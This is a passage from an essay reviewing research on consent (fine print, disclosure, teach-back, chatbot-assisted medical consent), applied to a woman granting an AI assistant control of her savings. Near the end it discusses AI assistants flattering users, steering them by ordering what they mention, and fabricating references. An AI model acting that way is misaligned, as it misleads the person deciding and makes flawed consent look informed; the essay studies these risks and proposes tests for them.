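People may hold a customer to a contract even when they think it unreasonable to expect the customer to read it. Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, asked 100 people about Kevin, who activates a credit card without reading the contract and later discovers a $5 fee for paying his bill online. When the contract was two pages long, 76% thought it reasonable to expect him to read it, compared with 34% when it was 15 pages long. Yet 82% said Kevin had consented to the fee in the long contract, compared with 86% for the short one. Participants also blamed him about equally in both cases.

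Length mattered somewhat more when the same people judged both versions. On a seven-point scale, they rated Kevin's blame 0.78 points lower and his consent 0.42 points lower when the contract was long. Seeing both versions probably drew their attention to how much he would have had to read. But someone who hears about a real dispute usually has only one contract to consider.

*The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2017) tested whether putting a harsh policy in a contract makes it seem more legitimate. The study randomly assigned participants to read about the policy as either a standard contract term or a company policy on the firm's website. Those who read about it as a contract term were more likely to think it legally enforceable and morally defensible, and less likely to object to it. The result was the same in a second sample, drawn from the general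 population.

The legal judgement is partly sensible, because a contract usually binds a customer more firmly than a web page does. The moral judgement is harder to justify, since the policy was just as harsh in both places and customers rarely read contracts. Wilkinson-Ryan adds that disclosing harsh terms in advance doesn't affect what people choose. If so, the disclosure helps the company in a later dispute but doesn't help the customer avoid the term.

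Hiding a term more thoroughly may not change people's minds either. In one comparison, an unfair car-rental term appeared either in a short contract at the counter or in a packet of papers the customer received after signing, with no sign that the packet contained further terms. *The Psychology of Misleadingness* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2025) reports that people considered the term fair and enforceable in both cases.

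The 2025 paper also reports a survey of 1,501 Americans, who each read about one misleading advertisement. In one version, a bank offers a "No Fee Checking Account" with a note that terms and conditions apply. Dan deposits $437, and the bank charges him $9 because his balance is under $500. Of the people who read this version, 85% called the advertisement misleading and 79% wanted state law to prohibit it. But 79% also said Dan had agreed to the transaction, whether or not he had read the note, and only a quarter would have let him escape the fee. Since 61% blamed Dan, at least 46% must have both blamed him and thought the advertisement was misleading.

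People were less forgiving when a shop misled a customer about the price, advertising a refrigerator for $499 and then charging $623. When the small print said only that the price might vary, 39% thought the customer had agreed to the higher price. Even when the small print gave the full price, only 52% thought so. Wilkinson-Ryan suggests that people may expect to know a price from the start, or may think it especially wrong to deceive someone about price.

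### Who complains

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers studied cases in which a seller lies about a fee, the contract discloses it, and the customer signs without reading. Their first experiment described a car dealer who tells a customer, William, that a payment plan has no fees, although the contract allows the dealer to charge $2.99 for every payment. They asked 57 people without legal training and 57 students and graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools about the case.

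Among people without legal training, 84% expected a court to make William pay, and 62% thought he had consented. Among those with legal training, 51% expected a court to make him pay, and 38% thought he had consented. But only 32% of people without legal training and 21% of those with it thought making him pay would be fair. So most people without legal training saw the fee as binding and consensual, but most did not see it as fair.

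In two more experiments, one with 100 people and one with about 300, participants said what they would do in the customer's place. The dealer lied in every version.

| Experiment | What the contract said about the fee | Would take legal action | Would just accept the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Nothing | 57% | 15% |
| Second | Disclosed it | 10% | 73% |
| Fourth | Nothing | 45% | 30% |
| Fourth | Disclosed it | 15% | 65% |
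| Fourth | Disclosed it, and participants learned about the law | 52% | 26% |

The fine print made a large difference, but some of that difference reflects sound legal reasoning. If a contract says nothing about a fee, the dealer has no contractual right to charge it, so the customer has a stronger case. The last row is better evidence that people misjudge the law. Participants in that row read that a court in William's state might release a customer who had relied on a seller's lie, even if the contract contradicted it. The share who would take legal action rose from 15% to 52%, which suggests that many of the others had underestimated William's chances.

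Learning about the law had less effect on whether they thought William had consented. On a seven-point scale, their average rating fell from 4.15 to 3.53, but it was only 1.78 when the contract didn't mention the fee.

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's second experiment gives little support for their further conclusion that fine print discourages people from warning others about a dishonest company. Five people wanted to damage the dealer's reputation when the contract disclosed the fee, and six did when it didn't. There was a clearer difference in how many planned to complain to the company or take other action outside the courts, which was 8% when the contract disclosed the fee and 32% when it didn't.

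The third experiment, with 151 people, tested how much the lie itself mattered. Participants thought customers were about equally obliged to pay a fee in the fine print whether or not the seller had lied about it. But when a phone company had promised unlimited calls and then charged for extra minutes, 52% would have taken some action, compared with 25% when it had made no such promise. For a car loan and a mortgage, the lie made almost no difference to what participants would do.

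All these participants were judging imaginary disputes, and real customers who have lost money might be angrier. But some people put up with bad terms even when they lose a lot by doing so. *Justifying Bad Deals* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2020) describes employees in California who refused better job offers because of non-compete clauses that the state bans. After the 2008 housing crash, homeowners also kept paying mortgages larger than their homes' value, when some could have saved hundreds of thousands of dollars by defaulting. They may have had other reasons, such as wanting to stay in their homes. The employees are a closer parallel to William, and their behavior fits Williams's (2024) observation that most consumers think contract terms bind them even when their state doesn't enforce them.

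Wilkinson-Ryan suspects that people defer to such terms partly for comfort, because they would rather think they made a choice than that they had no power over the outcome.

### When a warning makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the person making it behaves. If a financial adviser tells a client that he earns a commission on the fund he is recommending, the client can treat his advice with more suspicion. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing a conflict of interest can make the advice itself more biased.

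In an experiment by Cain and colleagues, people estimated the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high, and they exaggerated more when the people they advised knew about this incentive. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel entitled to exaggerate once they have given fair warning, and may also want to make up for the discount they expect people to apply. People do discount biased advice, but generally not by enough.

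Suppose a jar contains $18. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $20 and the client accepts it. With disclosure, he suggests $24, and she subtracts $2 because she knows he is biased. Although she was more careful this time, her estimate of $22 is further from the truth than the $20 she accepted without disclosure.

In 2019, Sah repeated the main experiment from a later study by the same team, in which advisers recommended sale prices for houses to people who had less information. The advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict of interest. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists only this replication and records it as successful.

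It is less clear how much disclosure harmed the people who received the advice. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made their estimates higher or less accurate. But when Sah combined the results with those of the original study, the recipients were financially worse off with disclosure than without it.

Disclosure sometimes makes advice worse, but in some of Sah's other experiments it made advisers less biased. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. They argue that conflicts of interest remain dangerous in medicine even when doctors disclose them.

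A record of consent could have a similar effect on the people who collect it. A company's staff may do less to reduce a risk if they believe that customers have knowingly accepted it. This is only an analogy, since these experiments tested advisers with a conflict of interest rather than companies that had obtained consent.

### The feeling of control

Asking for someone's permission can also make them feel safer than they are. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that people sometimes reveal more about themselves when they feel in control of their information, even if this puts them at greater risk. They call this the control paradox and compare it to drivers taking more risks because they are wearing seat belts.

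One of their experiments asked 134 students ten questions about behaviour such as stealing and taking drugs. The researchers said they would publish the anonymous answers in a research bulletin. In one group, answering a question gave permission to publish the answer, so students could keep something private only by leaving the question blank. The other groups had to tick a box to permit publication, and some had a separate box for each question.

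Students with a single box let the researchers publish a share of their answers about 25 percentage points higher than the first group did, and for those with a box for each question the share was about 36 points higher than the first group's. Yet all the students could keep any answer out of the bulletin, and the boxes mainly made this control more obvious.

The researchers also asked one group for permission to publish their gender, age and country of birth, which would make them much easier to identify. Every student in the group agreed, and they were no more cautious about the sensitive questions.

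In an earlier experiment, researchers asked 132 students to answer questions for profiles on a planned campus website. They told some students that the site would publish every profile, and the rest that it would publish a random half. The second group had less control over whether their profiles were published. Although their chance of exposure was half that of the first group, they answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

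Participants who were told their profile might never appear may have been less willing to answer because they saw little point in completing it. But they wrote about as much as the other group in answering open questions about their courses, which is some evidence against this. Two of the significance levels the paper reports don't match the statistics beside them, though the large gap in answers to intrusive questions doesn't depend on either.

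There seems to be no published direct replication, and related research is mixed. Brandimarte and colleagues think control makes people worry less about privacy and therefore disclose more. But when Masur and Ranzini closely repeated three well-known studies of information sharing on social networks, the people who worried more about privacy disclosed more.

The difficulty of managing privacy may matter too. DePaul University's *Privacy policies influence consumer behavior online, new study finds* describes experiments in which people who found privacy hard to manage shared less if they thought they were managing it themselves and more if they thought a company was managing it for them. If both sets of findings are right, control may encourage disclosure mainly when it seems easy to exercise, as it does when people only have to tick a box.

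### The ritual objection

Consent matters morally because it lets people decide what others may do to them. Critics argue that someone who signs without understanding has not made that decision, and that the signature is only a ritual. The institution collects it anyway because the signature protects the institution. Everyone then treats the matter as settled, so the person has a weaker complaint if things go wrong, and judges and regulators have less reason to ask whether the arrangement was acceptable. If the critics are right, such consent can be worse than none, because it leaves people just as exposed while making the outcome look like their own choice.

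Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught law at Yale, made this objection about medicine in *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient* (1984). Doctors had traditionally made decisions for their patients and told them little. American courts later required doctors to disclose risks but, Katz thought, not to share the decision. A doctor could recite the risks, collect a signature and remain in charge. Katz wanted conversations in which doctors would admit what they didn't know and find out what their patients wanted.

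The privacy scholar Daniel Solove doubts that better explanations would be enough online. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argues that too many companies collect data for anyone to assess them all. Harm also often comes from combining pieces of information that seemed harmless when people agreed to share them, so even a careful reader can't judge the risk in advance. Yet consent makes almost any use of the data legitimate.

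Wilkinson-Ryan similarly argues in *Contracts Without Terms* that giving customers the terms of a consumer contract is a ritual that no longer works as communication between the two sides, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Wilkinson-Ryan Paper*.

The experiments on fine print support much of this objection. People treat unread consent as real consent, and many would drop a complaint because of it. But signing doesn't make them approve of the practice. Most people thought William's fee was unfair and wanted to prohibit the bank's advertisement, and more than 80% wanted to ban hidden fees like Kevin's. So public opinion probably wouldn't stop a regulator from acting, even if individual customers blamed themselves.

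### Do people need to understand what they consent to?

A ritual can be useful even if nobody reads the words. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, explained why in *Consideration and Form* (1941), which discusses legal formalities such as written documents and wax seals. Formalities provide evidence of an agreement and give people a recognised way to show that they intend it to have legal force. They also make people pause, because an unusual act such as pressing a seal into hot wax reminds them that they are making a serious commitment.

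An "I agree" button still provides some evidence, and most people know that clicking it has legal force. But it seldom makes people pause, because they have clicked hundreds of similar buttons without consequence. Fuller's defence works better for formalities that are rare and take some effort. If Ruth had to visit a notary before giving away control of her savings, the trip might make her think again, even if she never read the document.

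Other philosophers argue that consent requires less understanding than the critics assume. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as a way of waiving particular claims. A patient who consents to an operation, for example, waives her normal claim not to be cut open, for a specific purpose. She has to know what she is permitting, but she doesn't need to know everything about it. No one could tell her everything anyway, because any description of an operation leaves something out.

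This is a good reply to anyone who demands complete understanding. A patient can validly agree to have her gallbladder removed even if she has forgotten how often complications occur. But it doesn't justify William's fee, because he didn't know he was giving anything up and the dealer had told him there were no fees. It may not validate the consent of trial participants who don't understand that treatments are assigned at random either, since one of the main things they give up is having a doctor choose their treatment.

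Gopal Sreenivasan, in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2003), separates what researchers should aim for from the minimum they must achieve. They should try to help participants understand, but if they have disclosed the facts properly, enrolling someone who hasn't taken them all in isn't necessarily wrong. This is most plausible when an ethics committee has already checked that the trial's risks are reasonable. No such committee reviews an ordinary phone contract before a customer signs it, so his argument is much weaker as a defence of unread fine print.

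Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021). They argue that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements with different purposes. Someone who hides or misrepresents an important fact gains improper control over another person's choice, which can make the consent invalid. But the person consenting only has to understand that she is giving permission, that she may refuse, and what she is permitting. Her consent can therefore be valid even if she doesn't understand some of the facts that others had a duty to disclose.

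Experiments on public opinion can't refute this account, because most people could be wrong about when consent is valid. The account also explains well what was wrong with William's consent, which is that the dealer lied to him.

Ruth could meet Millum and Bromwich's standard without knowing how the assistant chooses investments, but she would need to know that it could move all her savings without asking her. If she thought she was only letting it "take care of the bills", her consent to that power would be invalid even by this undemanding standard, although the company would have a record of her pressing "I understand".

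## Which consent procedures improve understanding, and could an AI use them?

Patients and trial participants often misunderstand what they have agreed to, but most of the evidence for this comes from ordinary consent procedures. Researchers have also run more than a hundred trials of procedures meant to improve understanding, and understanding improved in many of them. The most promising procedures ask people questions and correct their mistakes, which an AI could also do.

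### Asking questions and correcting mistakes

The most encouraging figures come from a systematic review of 52 trials of consent to surgery and other treatment, covering 2008 to 2018. The trials compared 60 interventions with standard consent, which is usually a conversation with a clinician and a form to sign. An intervention counted as a success if its patients scored higher on a test of understanding by a statistically significant margin.

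| Type of intervention | Number tested | Improved understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Written material | 14 | 6 (43%) |
| Videos, pictures and models | 27 | 15 (56%) |
| Several types combined | 3 | 2 (67%) |
| Interactive digital programs | 13 | 11 (85%) |
| Spoken discussion with testing or teach-back | 3 | 3 (100%) |

In spoken testing, a clinician asks patients questions after the explanation and goes over whatever they got wrong. Teach-back is a version in which patients explain the decision in their own words. Some of the digital programs also tested people and gave them feedback. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, cite these results and conclude that conventional interactive tools have better evidence than AI.

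An older review of consent to research, *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013), reported much less favourable results. Understanding improved significantly in only one of three interventions that used testing and feedback, and in three of six that used extended discussion, meaning a longer or more structured conversation with a doctor, nurse or researcher.

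The two reviews disagree less than these counts suggest. Two of Nishimura's three testing interventions come from a study of people with mental illness, with only 24 people in one comparison and 32 in the other. Those who answered questions scored 68% and 67%, compared with 57% for those who didn't. Chance can easily produce a gap of that size between such small groups, so neither result was significant. In the third comparison, of 100 elderly volunteers, those who repeated a quiz after making mistakes scored 89%, compared with 69% for the others.

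The largest of the three successful spoken interventions in the treatment review, with 575 American surgical patients, had a much smaller effect. Patients whose doctors asked them to repeat back the main points scored 71.4%, compared with 68.2% for the rest. Because of the difference in trial size, this three-point gain counts as a success while gains of ten or eleven points in small trials count as failures.

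A more intensive form of testing did better in a Finnish trial of 100 patients awaiting back surgery. All of them received the usual explanation, and half also took a written test and then went through their mistakes with a nurse by phone. On admission, the tested patients averaged 21.6 correct answers out of 27, compared with 15.4 for the others. The benefit of testing probably depends on how much teaching follows it.

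### The size of the effect

Reviewers can avoid the problem with counting successes by averaging effect sizes. Because studies use different tests, reviewers first convert each result to a standardized mean difference. They subtract the average score under standard consent from the average under the new procedure, then divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary.

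Suppose patients under standard consent average 12 out of 20 on a comprehension test, with a standard deviation of 4. A new procedure that improved scores by a standardized mean difference of 0.53 would raise the average to about 14. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average patient under the new procedure would do better than about 70% of patients under standard consent.

Nishimura and colleagues' abstract gives the average effect of extended discussion on understanding as 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.84, but their main text gives 1.03 for the same analysis. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because the paper also divides these studies into subgroups in three ways, and all six subgroup averages are above 0.53. Both figures favour longer conversations, but the average is based on only four studies. In a trial outside that analysis, cancer patients who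 received an extra phone call from a nurse scored 83%, compared with 66% for those who didn't.

Simplified and redesigned consent forms had an even larger average effect, 1.73. That figure is hard to believe, and better forms probably help only a little. Among the 21 comparisons of such forms for which Nishimura and colleagues list scores, the median gain was only three percentage points. The average effect was 2.23 in simulated trials but 0.57 in real ones, where the confidence interval included zero.

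Testing may work less well for research than for treatment because research is harder to explain. In *Digital tools in the informed consent process*, Gesualdo, Daverio and colleagues (2021) found that digital tools improved understanding in 28 of 37 studies of consent to treatment, but only 12 of 24 studies of consent to research. Most patients have a rough idea of what an operation is, but few have come across randomization.

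The quality of these trials is also a concern. The treatment review rated 44% of its studies at high risk of bias and none at low risk, often because patients or the people testing them knew who had received the new consent procedure. Many interventions were also added to standard consent, so some of the benefit may come from patients spending more time on the information and hearing it twice.

### Learning the answers to the quiz

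People who take a quiz may learn its answers without understanding much else. *Interactive Informed Consent* (Rowbotham, Astin and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial that can partly distinguish learning the answers from broader understanding. Patients received a consent form for a study of nerve damage from chemotherapy, on paper or on a tablet. The tablet version began with a video and ended with a quiz. After a wrong answer, it returned patients to the relevant part of the form before they tried again.

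The next day, the tablet group answered 75% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for the paper group. The tablet group did better on the five questions repeated from the quiz (85% versus 63%), but also on the seven new ones (68% versus 54%), so they knew more about the rest of the study too.

The quiz may not fully explain the difference in scores, because the tablet group also saw the video and spent about 23 minutes on the material, compared with 13 for the paper group. About a quarter of the patients never took the next day's test. Despite their better scores, the tablet group didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher than the paper group did.

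In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) tested quizzes online, where people usually agree without reading. They asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents saw the app's privacy policy in one of six designs, then answered six questions about it. They needed five correct answers to pass.

The most successful design followed the policy with seven slides of simple questions and answers, each shown for at least five seconds. Only 41.7% of parents who saw it passed at the first attempt, and no design did significantly better than plain text. In three of the designs, parents who failed had to review the material and try again, and 66.4% of them improved their score. Some may simply have tried a different answer, because they knew which questions they had got wrong.

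The other three designs let parents consent whatever their score, and 97.3% of those who failed consented. Some of these parents may have understood the policy by the time they agreed, because they had just seen the correct answers, and none of them was making a real decision. But the result suggests that telling people they have misunderstood something rarely makes them stop. If an AI told Ruth about her mistakes and then offered her an "accept" button, she might press it anyway.

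### How long the gains last

*Interventions to promote informed consent* (2013), a Cochrane review, combined trials of ways to improve consent to operations and other invasive procedures. The interventions raised patients' knowledge by 0.53 standard deviations when tested within a day, 0.68 over the next two weeks and 0.78 after that. The benefit can therefore outlast the conversation, but the rising figures don't mean that patients learned more as time passed, since different trials tested people at different times.

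Trials differ in how long the benefit lasted. In the Finnish trial, the patients whom the nurse had phoned still gave more correct answers after six months, 20.3 compared with 14.6. A tablet program about kidney transplants put patients almost seven points ahead on a 31-point test, but the gap later shrank to about three points. An educational module for women having keyhole surgery helped at first, but the benefit later disappeared.

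Forgetting matters more for an ongoing arrangement like Ruth's than for an operation, which is soon over. If she forgot after three months that the assistant could move her savings without asking, she would have no reason to watch for it.

### Do better-informed people choose differently?

Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that supplement a conversation with a clinician. They set out the options, describe their benefits and harms, and help people work out what matters most to them. The latest Cochrane review of these aids, Stacey, Lewis and colleagues' *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants.

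Compared with usual care, decision aids raised knowledge by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. People who used them were 1.94 times as likely to judge risks accurately. If 30 in 100 patients would judge the risks accurately without an aid, about 58 would do so with one. Using an aid during the consultation lengthened it by only a minute and a half.

Stacey and colleagues also found that people who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. This outcome is closer to the purpose of consent than a knowledge score is, but the evidence is weaker. According to Cochrane's plain-language version, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, only a small share of the trials measured this outcome. Using an aid made no difference to how much people regretted their decisions.

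Knowing more doesn't necessarily make people more or less likely to choose treatment. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* combined 58 trials of decision aids, with 14,981 adults. The aids improved knowledge, but patients who used them were about as likely as others to choose surgery or another invasive treatment (ratio 0.97, confidence interval 0.90 to 1.04). The effect differed between types of surgery. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* describes an earlier review in which men who used an aid were 12% less likely to intend to be screened.

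A decision aid can change many patients' decisions without changing the total number who choose surgery. Suppose 50 of 100 patients would have chosen surgery without an aid. If the aid leads ten of those 50 to decline surgery and ten of the other patients to choose it, the total is still 50, but 20 patients have decided differently. So an AI's questions haven't necessarily failed if most people still hand over control afterwards.

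### Teach-back with Ruth

*Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) describes teach-back as a cycle in which the clinician explains something, asks the patient to say it back, corrects any mistakes and asks again, for as long as necessary. The clinician first says something like "I want to make sure I explained correctly", so that patients don't feel tested.

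Suppose Ruth's assistant has explained the standing authority she asked for. It says it wants to be sure it explained this properly and asks her to describe in her own words what will change tomorrow. Ruth replies, "You'll pay the bills and look after my savings, and you'll check with me before you do anything big."

The last part is wrong, and a yes-or-no question could easily have missed the mistake. If the assistant had asked whether she understood that it would act without her approval, Ruth might have said yes while thinking of the electricity bill. From her own words, the assistant can tell that she is counting on a safeguard that won't exist. Her mistake is understandable, since she approves every payment now.

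The assistant doesn't need to repeat the whole explanation. It says that it hadn't made this clear, that it wouldn't check with her, however large the amount, and that it could move all her savings into a fund this afternoon. Then it asks her what would happen if it decided in March to sell the fund at a loss. It hasn't mentioned that situation, so she can't just repeat its words.

"You'd sell it and I'd find out later," Ruth says. "But I could tell you to undo it." She now understands that the assistant won't ask first, but she makes a second mistake. She can take back its authority at any time, but that won't bring back money it has already lost. The assistant tells her this and asks her again what she could recover.

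Ruth may now say that this isn't what she wanted. The assistant can then offer to pay household bills up to a monthly limit and keep asking about her savings. Or she may say that she could lose the money for good and accepts this because she is tired of managing it. The assistant then has no further reason to doubt her understanding, even if she has forgotten the fund's name. If, after several attempts, she still describes a safeguard that doesn't exist, the assistant could start with the bills and return to the savings another day.

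A conversation like this needn't take long. *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and colleagues, 2022) tested teach-back with 34 volunteers who pretended to need gallbladder surgery, with medical students playing the surgeons. Teach-back added about two and a half minutes. The teach-back group averaged 8.35 out of 10 on a true-or-false quiz, compared with 7.38 for the others. Only five volunteers knew that diarrhoea or similar changes are common after the surgery, and all five were in the teach-back group.

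The trial was tiny, and none of the volunteers was facing an operation. The researchers also told every volunteer to consent, so the trial can't show whether teach-back affects people's decisions.

In practice, doctors seldom use teach-back. The review by Seely, Higgs and Nigh describes a 2019 study in which trainee doctors believed they used it 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time. Software could use teach-back every time, but people would probably stop answering carefully if they had to do it for every small request.

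### Trials of chatbots

Researchers were testing computer programs that explain consent forms well before ChatGPT. Nishimura and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which an interactive program did about as well as a human. Both worked better than having people read the form alone, but only for people with adequate health literacy. The comparison between the program and the human involved just 18 volunteers.

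*Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies published from 2020 onwards. In most of these studies, experts judged answers or documents that chatbots had produced. The review describes three randomized trials in which patients used ChatGPT as part of the consent process.

| Trial | What the ChatGPT group did | Main results |
|---|---|---|
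| Turkey, 2023, coronary angiography | Put their questions to ChatGPT, while others had consent led by a doctor | Better understanding of the risks, with similar satisfaction |
| Canada, 2024, vasectomy | Used ChatGPT before their appointment | Clinicians rated their understanding at 8.8, compared with 6.7; consultations took 7.7 minutes, compared with 10.6 |
| China, 2025, knee replacement | Had consent with ChatGPT's help | Anxiety score of 10.5 after consent, compared with 12.8; greater satisfaction with the preparation |

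Only the Turkish result concerns what patients understood. The Canadian trial reported clinicians' impressions, and a patient who arrives with good questions may seem to understand more than she does. Lower anxiety in the Chinese trial is welcome if patients were needlessly afraid, but a chatbot could also calm people by understating the risks. *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* describes this trial as a pilot with a relatively small sample. The trial included only people who completed the surgery and all the questionnaires, so it left out anyone who changed their mind about the operation.

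Other studies mostly measured how people felt. In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Surgical Consent* (Teasdale, Mills and Costello, 2024), 86 people, including medical staff, discussed an imaginary tonsillectomy with GPT-4. Of these, 86% found the information clear and 71% felt sufficiently informed. These are self-ratings, and no comparison group talked to a doctor instead.

*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* examined consent to hip replacement under a doctor's supervision. Patients thought a human doctor was essential, and using ChatGPT did not clearly change their minds. Those whose chatbot could look up reference documents became more satisfied with how they received information, while those who used ordinary ChatGPT did not.

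An AI could also write the questions. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote summaries and multiple-choice questions from consent forms for cancer trials. More than 80% of the people surveyed said the summaries improved their understanding, and the questions agreed with human annotations more than 85% of the time. GPT-4 made mistakes when it went beyond what the forms said.

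Today's models are far more capable than the ones in these studies, and would probably explain things better. But none of these studies used a chatbot for the full teach-back cycle and then tested patients independently. The case for using an AI for teach-back combines fairly good evidence for the procedure with early evidence that chatbots can explain medical decisions.

### The debate over "Consent-GPT"

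Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) asked in *Consent-GPT* whether hospitals could ethically delegate part of the consent process to a chatbot. Surgeons already delegate much of it to junior doctors, who often lack the time and knowledge to do it well. In a survey of 550 UK surgeons, almost half completed their consent discussions in ten minutes or less. A patient could question a chatbot for as long as she liked, in her own language, days before the operation.

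One objection is that an AI can't take consent, because it can't be morally responsible for what follows. Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, accept that many philosophical theories imply this, and so assume that a clinician remains responsible. The clinician would also judge whether the patient is capable of deciding and is doing so freely. This answers the objection but reduces the benefit, because the clinician must either spend time checking the whole conversation or take responsibility for parts they haven't checked.

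Another objection is that consent depends on a relationship of trust. Dababneh and colleagues argue that patients may find a chatbot impersonal, and that people who are older, poorer or less able to read could benefit least from it. They suggest that the chatbot provide information while the doctor spends more time on what the patient wants. This division is sensible if hospitals give doctors that time, but a hospital under pressure might shorten the appointment instead.

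Allen and colleagues surveyed 376 British adults, who all read the same conversation about gallbladder surgery. Some believed the patient had talked to the surgeon, others to a junior doctor, and others to Consent-GPT. According to Koliou and colleagues, 87.6% thought consent through the AI was valid, but only 59.5% were satisfied with it. More than 93% were satisfied when they thought a human had said the same things.

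This gap is striking because the patient supposedly had two weeks to use the app, but only ten minutes with either human, on the morning of the operation. People seem to value something about talking to a doctor besides the information they receive. The high figure for validity is weaker evidence about whether an AI informs people well because, as Allen and colleagues note, the public often cares more about whether a person was capable of making an informed decision than about whether he actually made one.

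### Patience, persuasion and borrowed answers

An AI has advantages as a questioner. It can explain something for the fifth time without becoming irritated, and Ruth may find it easier to admit confusion to software than to a person. It can use her own bills and savings as examples. It can also adjust its language. One study in Dababneh and colleagues' review found that asking ChatGPT to simplify its answers lowered their reading level from twelfth grade to about seventh without a loss of quality.

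Simplifying can remove important information, though. Koliou and colleagues describe a Korean study in which an AI made information about liver surgery easier to read, but reviewers thought its descriptions of the risks had become worse. Chatbots can also invent things. In another study that Dababneh and colleagues reviewed, 37% of the references ChatGPT supplied were fabricated. Ruth's assistant could reduce this danger by taking facts about its powers from its settings and by saying when it didn't know something.

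Persuasion is harder to detect because everything the AI says may be true. An assistant that knows Ruth is tired could begin with the evenings she would free up and mention the risk to her savings last. Koliou and colleagues want medical AI to stay neutral and avoid designs that favour surgery. A developer could test for persuasion by randomly giving some people the AI's tailored explanation and others a fixed, balanced one. If both groups understood the arrangement equally well but many more people handed over control after the tailored explanation, the AI would probably be persuading them.

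Flattery is a particular danger for teach-back, which works only if the questioner will say when an answer is wrong. Chatbots tend to agree with their users. When Ruth says that the assistant will "take care of the bills", a chatbot might praise her summary and move on. She would then be more confident in her mistake, and the record would make it look as if she had passed a test.

Ruth could also get her answers elsewhere, and then a fluent answer would not be good evidence that she understands. If the assistant asks her to type an explanation, she could have another chatbot write it, or her son could type it for her. People have more reason to do this when a wrong answer blocks something they want, so a strict check may encourage it. Asking her to answer aloud, with follow-up questions about her own accounts, would make it harder to get answers elsewhere, though she could still read from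 a screen.

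## How far does this evidence apply to handing control to an AI?

Most of the people in this research were agreeing to an operation, a clinical trial or a software licence. Ruth is asking her assistant to make hundreds of decisions over several years, and nobody could list them in advance. Her request differs from consenting to surgery or software in five ways that affect how hard it is to check her choice.

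| | Surgery | Software licence | Standing authority for Ruth's assistant | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone describe the consequences? | Fairly well, from earlier patients | Yes, but few people read the description | Its present powers, yes; its future decisions and abilities, no | Harder |
| How long does the permission last? | One operation | As long as the customer uses the program | Until Ruth ends it | Harder to do once, easier to repeat |
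| Is it reversible? | Usually not | Mostly, and little is at stake | She can take back the authority, but not everything done with it | Easier for small tasks, harder for large ones |
| Who gains from a yes? | The patient, and often the hospital | The customer and the seller | Ruth, and the company whose product asks the questions | Harder |
| Does the person want to be asked? | Usually expects it | Rarely | Perhaps not, since she is tired of being asked | Harder |

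### Agreeing to what nobody can describe yet

A surgeon can tell a patient how often an operation has gone wrong for other people. The assistant has one advantage, because it can look up its own permissions and tell Ruth exactly which accounts it can reach. But it can't tell her what it will do in the next stock market crash, or what it will be able to do after an update. She may give permission to an assistant that pays bills and picks funds, and find later that the same permission covers one that can negotiate with her bank.

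Thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 left a similar problem open. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers still need to work out when certifying an agent once is enough, and how oversight should change when someone updates the agent or connects it to new tools.

Medicine has a precedent in biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health records for research, including studies that nobody has yet thought of. *Public Attitudes toward Biobanking of Human Biological Material for Research Purposes* describes the main kinds of consent that a biobank could seek:

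- Specific consent covers one study with a defined purpose, risks and benefits.
- Broad consent covers a wide range of future studies, within some limits.
- Dynamic consent uses a website or app to keep donors informed and let them change which research they allow.

Specific consent is closest to the ordinary ideal of informed consent, but biobanks can't rely on it because many scientists in different places use the same samples. For Ruth, specific consent would mean approving every payment, which is what she wants to stop doing.

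### Broad consent

Under broad consent, donors don't know what the studies will be, but they can know who will decide. *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach*, on Malaysian biobanks, distinguishes broad consent from blanket consent, where donors allow any use, partly by whether a governing body provides oversight. Everyone interviewed said their biobanks used broad consent, but the study argues that they described something closer to blanket consent.

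Many people are content to let others decide. In *Research based on existing clinical data and biospecimens*, 62.5% of hospital patients preferred broad consent and 37.5% preferred specific information. *Research participants’ perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* describes one study in which 85.9% of participants accepted regional ethics committees deciding how researchers used their blood, but another in which 59.8% wanted some limit on their consent.

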